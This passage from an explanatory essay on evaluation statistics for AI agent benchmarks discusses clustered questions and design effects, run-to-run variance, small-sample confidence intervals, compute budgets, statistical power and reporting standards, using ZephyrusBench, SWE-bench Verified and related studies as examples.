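All these formulas assume independent questions, but 100 questions built from one template contain less information than 100 unrelated ones.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much this matters on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many versions. Qiu repeatedly tested a small maths model on draws of 100 problems. The standard deviation of the score across draws was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten versions of each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, but with ten templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time.

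The design effect is the factor by which such grouping increases the variance, the square of the standard error:

Design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

*m* is the number of questions per template. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a template are unrelated and 1 if an agent always gets either all or none of a template's questions right. ZephyrusBench has 49 question types, with an average of 45.5 questions each. The table shows how different values of ρ would affect the uncertainty in the Reflective agent's score of 58.9%.

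| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent questions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,230 | 1.0 points |
| 0.037 (software bugs from one code repository) | 2.6 | 842 | 1.7 points |
| 0.1 (invented) | 5.5 | 409 | 2.4 points |
| 0.74 (GSM-Symbolic templates) | 33.9 | 66 | 6.1 points |

The values 0.037 and 0.74 are Qiu's estimates. The 0.74 is for averages over 16 attempts per problem, which remove much of the luck, so it would be lower for single attempts. On the other hand, the table assumes all question types are the same size. Many types on ZephyrusBench have about 10 questions and one has 200, so the average question shares its type with roughly 95 others. With ρ at 0.1, that raises the design effect from 5.5 to 10.5.

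The design effect applies when a reader wants to estimate how an agent would do on weather questions in general, because differences between question types then matter a great deal. It doesn't apply to an estimate for new questions of the same 49 types in the same proportions, since the types stay fixed. Qiu found the same distinction in SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 software bugs come from 12 code repositories. With five bugs from each of eight repositories, scores varied slightly less than with 40 random bugs, since only ten repositories had enough bugs to qualify and the draw covered most of them. With 20 bugs from each of two repositories, the standard deviation was 25% higher than with 40 random bugs, so the sample was only about as precise as 26 random bugs.

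In a comparison between agents, ρ measures whether one agent's advantage is consistent within a question type. On ZephyrusBench it sometimes is. One easy type has 104 questions about which part of a region had the highest or lowest value of a variable. With gpt-oss-120b, the Reflective agent answered 77 correctly and the Direct agent 50. That lead of 27 questions is larger than the Reflective agent's lead of about 18 on the whole benchmark, so without this type the Direct agent would have been ahead by about 0.4 points.

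Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which accounts for such correlations. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large as the ordinary standard error for Anthropic's models. But the method needs many groups. Qiu tried a similar technique, resampling whole repositories, and the 95% intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. Qiu instead estimates ρ from other systems' earlier results, which worked well for a typical new system on SWE-bench Verified. The hard level of ZephyrusBench has only nine question types, too few for reliable clustered standard errors.

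### The same agent on different runs

A second source of error is the agent itself, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. This is why the three identical runs of gpt-oss-120b's Reflective agent in *Zephyrus* scored 28.7%, 26.2% and 24.3% on the hard tasks.

These scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The paper gives 1.79 because it divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of runs, but estimating how much future runs will vary requires dividing by one less than that. With only three runs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.1 to 14 points.

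For an average score of 26.4% on about 480 questions, the standard error formula gives 2.0 points. It would be wrong to add the run-to-run variation on top, because the formula already includes it. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

Variance = (variance in difficulty between questions + average variance of repeated answers to one question) / *n*

Repeated runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from ones a model never gets right to ones it always gets right. Two attempts per question reduce the variance by a third, and four reduce it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

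*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much scores vary between identical runs. It covered three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings, with ten runs of each combination on SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. If each agent is run only once, a "gain" of 2 or 3 points could easily appear between two copies of the same agent.

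Identical runs diverged even at temperature 0, the most predictable setting. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B matched for the first 93 tokens, then differed slightly in wording. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model under test. With one of the two agent programs, DeepSWE-preview's average score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature was set to 0.

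Repeated runs can also make a large gain look less certain. An example is the 8.3 points that gpt-oss-120b apparently gained on hard weather questions from perfect forecasts, which compares one run with the average of three. Judged only by the variation between runs, the standard error of that gain is

2.2 × √(1 + 1/3) ≈ 2.5 points

The gain is 3.3 standard errors, which is above the usual significance threshold of 1.96. But because the standard deviation comes from only three runs, the threshold here is 4.3, and the gain falls short of it. The gain is probably real, given the tool-removal results, but a few more runs would settle the question.

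*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) is stricter, warning that a small p-value cannot make a comparison of single runs reliable. (A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.) Under Miller's assumptions, this goes too far, because a test across 2,230 questions already accounts for luck that affects each question separately. The warning does apply when something affects a whole run, such as an hour-long outage of a forecasting tool.

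### Gains of a single question

When Varambally and colleagues removed the simulator, scores rose on two types of forecasting question, but each rise was probably just one more right answer, from 7 to 8 out of 21 and from 2 to 3 out of 6.

The 95% interval for 2 out of 6 runs from about 10% to 70%, and for 3 out of 6 from 19% to 81%. A paired comparison leads to the same conclusion. If two equally good agents disagree on one question, one of them has to come out ahead. To reach the 5% significance level, they must disagree on at least six questions, with the same agent right every time:

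2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 3%

On a six-question sample, the agent would therefore have to go from no right answers to all six.

These examples are even weaker evidence because the team found them by looking at question types on which the score had risen without the simulator. With 49 types, some will rise by a question or two by chance. The team could test its explanation, that agents sometimes pick the simulator by mistake, by counting how often they do so on forecasting questions and how often those answers are wrong.

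A single task can also dominate a larger comparison. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a test in which one setup led another by 0.054 on a group of tasks but by 0.300 on one task. The scoring program printed three decimal places, but nobody had repeated the runs, so even the first decimal place may not be stable.

### A dispute about error bars

The interval from 10% to 70% comes from the Wilson method, which suits small samples better than the simple formula. The simple formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results roughly follow a bell curve. Miller considers the formula adequate for benchmarks with many questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many important benchmarks are too small for it.

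The simple formula for standard error fails most obviously at scores of 0% and 100%. GPT-4 answered none of GAIA's 75 Level 3 questions correctly, and the formula gives that score a standard error of zero, as if the model could never succeed. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 4.9%.

Simple 95% intervals are also unreliable for less extreme scores. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, they contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and even less often with fewer questions. Wilson intervals did well, as did a Bayesian method that treats all true scores as equally likely before updating on the results. For a score of 2 out of 6, the Bayesian interval also runs from about 10% to 71%.

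The main simulations give the Bayesian method an advantage because they draw the true scores from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the method generally still did at least as well as the simple formula. They argue against relying on the formula even for large benchmarks, because nobody can say in advance how large a benchmark must be for it to work well, and the alternatives take only a few lines of code.

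They also criticize Miller's clustered standard errors, which gave overly narrow intervals in simulations with little data. They argue that a benchmark with several kinds of tasks does not count as one large sample, so each kind needs its own error bars. For ZephyrusBench, the simple formula is fine for the total number of right answers but a poor choice for the 29 medium question types with about ten questions each.

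### Equal budgets and the cost of a gain

A statistically significant gain may still come from something other than the tools. On ZephyrusBench, the text-only model gives one short answer, while the Reflective agent can take up to 20 rounds. All models that can reason at length used the same high reasoning setting, which makes the comparison fairer, but the agent still has more chances to catch a mistake.

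Extra attempts alone can produce a large gain. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview, run with one agent program, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 52.9% when any success in five attempts counted. Comparing a best-of-five score with a single-attempt score could therefore show a gain of 18.5 points between identical agents. DeepSWE-preview solved only 15.5% of the tasks on all five attempts, so it would seem much weaker to someone who needs a fix to work every time.

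The best of several runs is a sensible measure when people want one good idea. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) uses agents to look for improvements on scientific problems, and includes four runs of the same agent on each of six benchmarks. Gains from routine engineering, such as a stronger underlying network, recurred from run to run, while gains that depended on a new insight varied more. When a result is the best of several runs, it should be compared with the best of the same number of baseline runs.

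*RideWay* (Han, Fang et al., 2026), a test of agents that book taxi rides, gave all 24 models the same prompts, tools and three attempts per task. It left out models with hidden reasoning because outsiders can't see how much work those models do before they act. This makes the budgets comparable but excludes many of the strongest systems. Another option is to allow every system the same amount of money or computing time.

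Even with equal limits, one agent may do much more work than another. With GPT-5.2, the Reflective agent made about 140,000 tool calls on ZephyrusBench and the Direct agent about 107,000. Most were quick map lookups, but the Reflective agent also ran 700 more forecasts. Its 1.2-point lead amounts to about 27 more right answers, with roughly 26 extra forecasts and 25 extra turns for each one. If the lead is due to chance, the extra work didn't improve accuracy.

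Whether extra work is wasteful depends partly on whether the customer notices it. Han and colleagues had people choose the more efficient of two successful bookings, and used these choices to build a score. The score starts at 1 for a successful booking and shrinks with each tool call or message beyond what a human support worker needed. An extra message to the customer carried about twice the penalty of an extra tool call. On new tasks, the score predicted people's choices 90.6% of the time when the bookings differed in the number of messages, but no better than chance when they differed only in tool calls. Some extra tool calls are useful checks, and a simple count doesn't separate them from pointless ones.

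### "No significant gain" is not "no gain"

Suppose an agent scores 1 point higher than its baseline on the 965 hard weather questions, and the two disagree on 20% of them. The standard error of the gain is 1.4 points, so its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points. The gain is not statistically significant, but the interval includes a gain of 3 points, which might matter to a forecaster.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real gain of a given size. To have an 80% chance of finding a gain *g* at the 5% significance level, a paired comparison of independent questions needs about

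*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − *g*²) / *g*²

The number 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the power. The next table applies the formula to a gain of 3 points. The last row is for two systems with unrelated results and scores of about 26% and 29%.

| Share of questions on which the systems disagree | Questions needed to detect 3 points | Smallest gain 965 questions can detect |
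|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 1,740 | 4.0 points |
| 30% | 2,610 | 4.9 points |
| 40% (unrelated results) | 3,500 | 5.7 points |

The hard level is therefore just large enough to detect a 3-point gain if the two systems agree on 90% of the questions, and too small if they agree on fewer. In Miller's example, which uses different assumptions, detecting the same gain takes 969 questions. The tool-removal tests used only half the questions, so they could easily have missed gains of 4 or 5 points from the simulator or the climatology tool.

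Grouping by question type further raises the number of questions needed. With about 107 questions per hard type, even a ρ of 0.02 gives a design effect of 3.1, which raises the requirement in the first row from 860 questions to about 2,700. For a conclusion about hard weather questions in general, adding new types would help more than adding questions of the same nine types, which would not help much.

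When the questions are fixed, researchers can run each agent more times instead. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical run-to-run variation on SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 5-point gain takes two runs per agent, a 2-point gain about 9, and a 1-point gain about 36. These numbers apply to the same 500 tasks and don't show whether the gain would carry over to others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used the most runs, with 52 of each combination on a single coding task. That many runs measure the variation on that task precisely but provide little information about other tasks.

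Showing that there is no useful gain is harder than failing to find one. Researchers first have to decide what difference is too small to matter, for example less than 2 points in either direction. The whole 95% interval for the difference in scores then has to fit within that range. If the systems disagree on 20% of the questions, this takes at least 1,900 questions, even if their scores are equal.

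### What benchmark papers should report

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) turned requirements like these into a checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. Its criteria include reporting statistical significance, explaining how to interpret the results and providing suitable baselines. None of the ten popular agent benchmarks they checked, including GAIA, met all of the reporting criteria.

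One of their findings shows why baselines matter as much as error bars. On τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent passes these tasks by leaving the database alone, so one that does nothing scores 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. The standard error wouldn't reveal this problem, because adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't fix it.

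Miller suggests reporting the number of questions, the number of groups and the standard error with each score. For each pair of models, Miller also suggests reporting the gap, its paired standard error and the correlation between their results. *Zephyrus* includes a text-only baseline and repeat runs for one model, which is more than many papers offer, but its main results table has no standard errors. A file with each agent's result on every question would let readers calculate these figures and judge whether GPT-5-Mini's 2.7-point gain could be due to chance.
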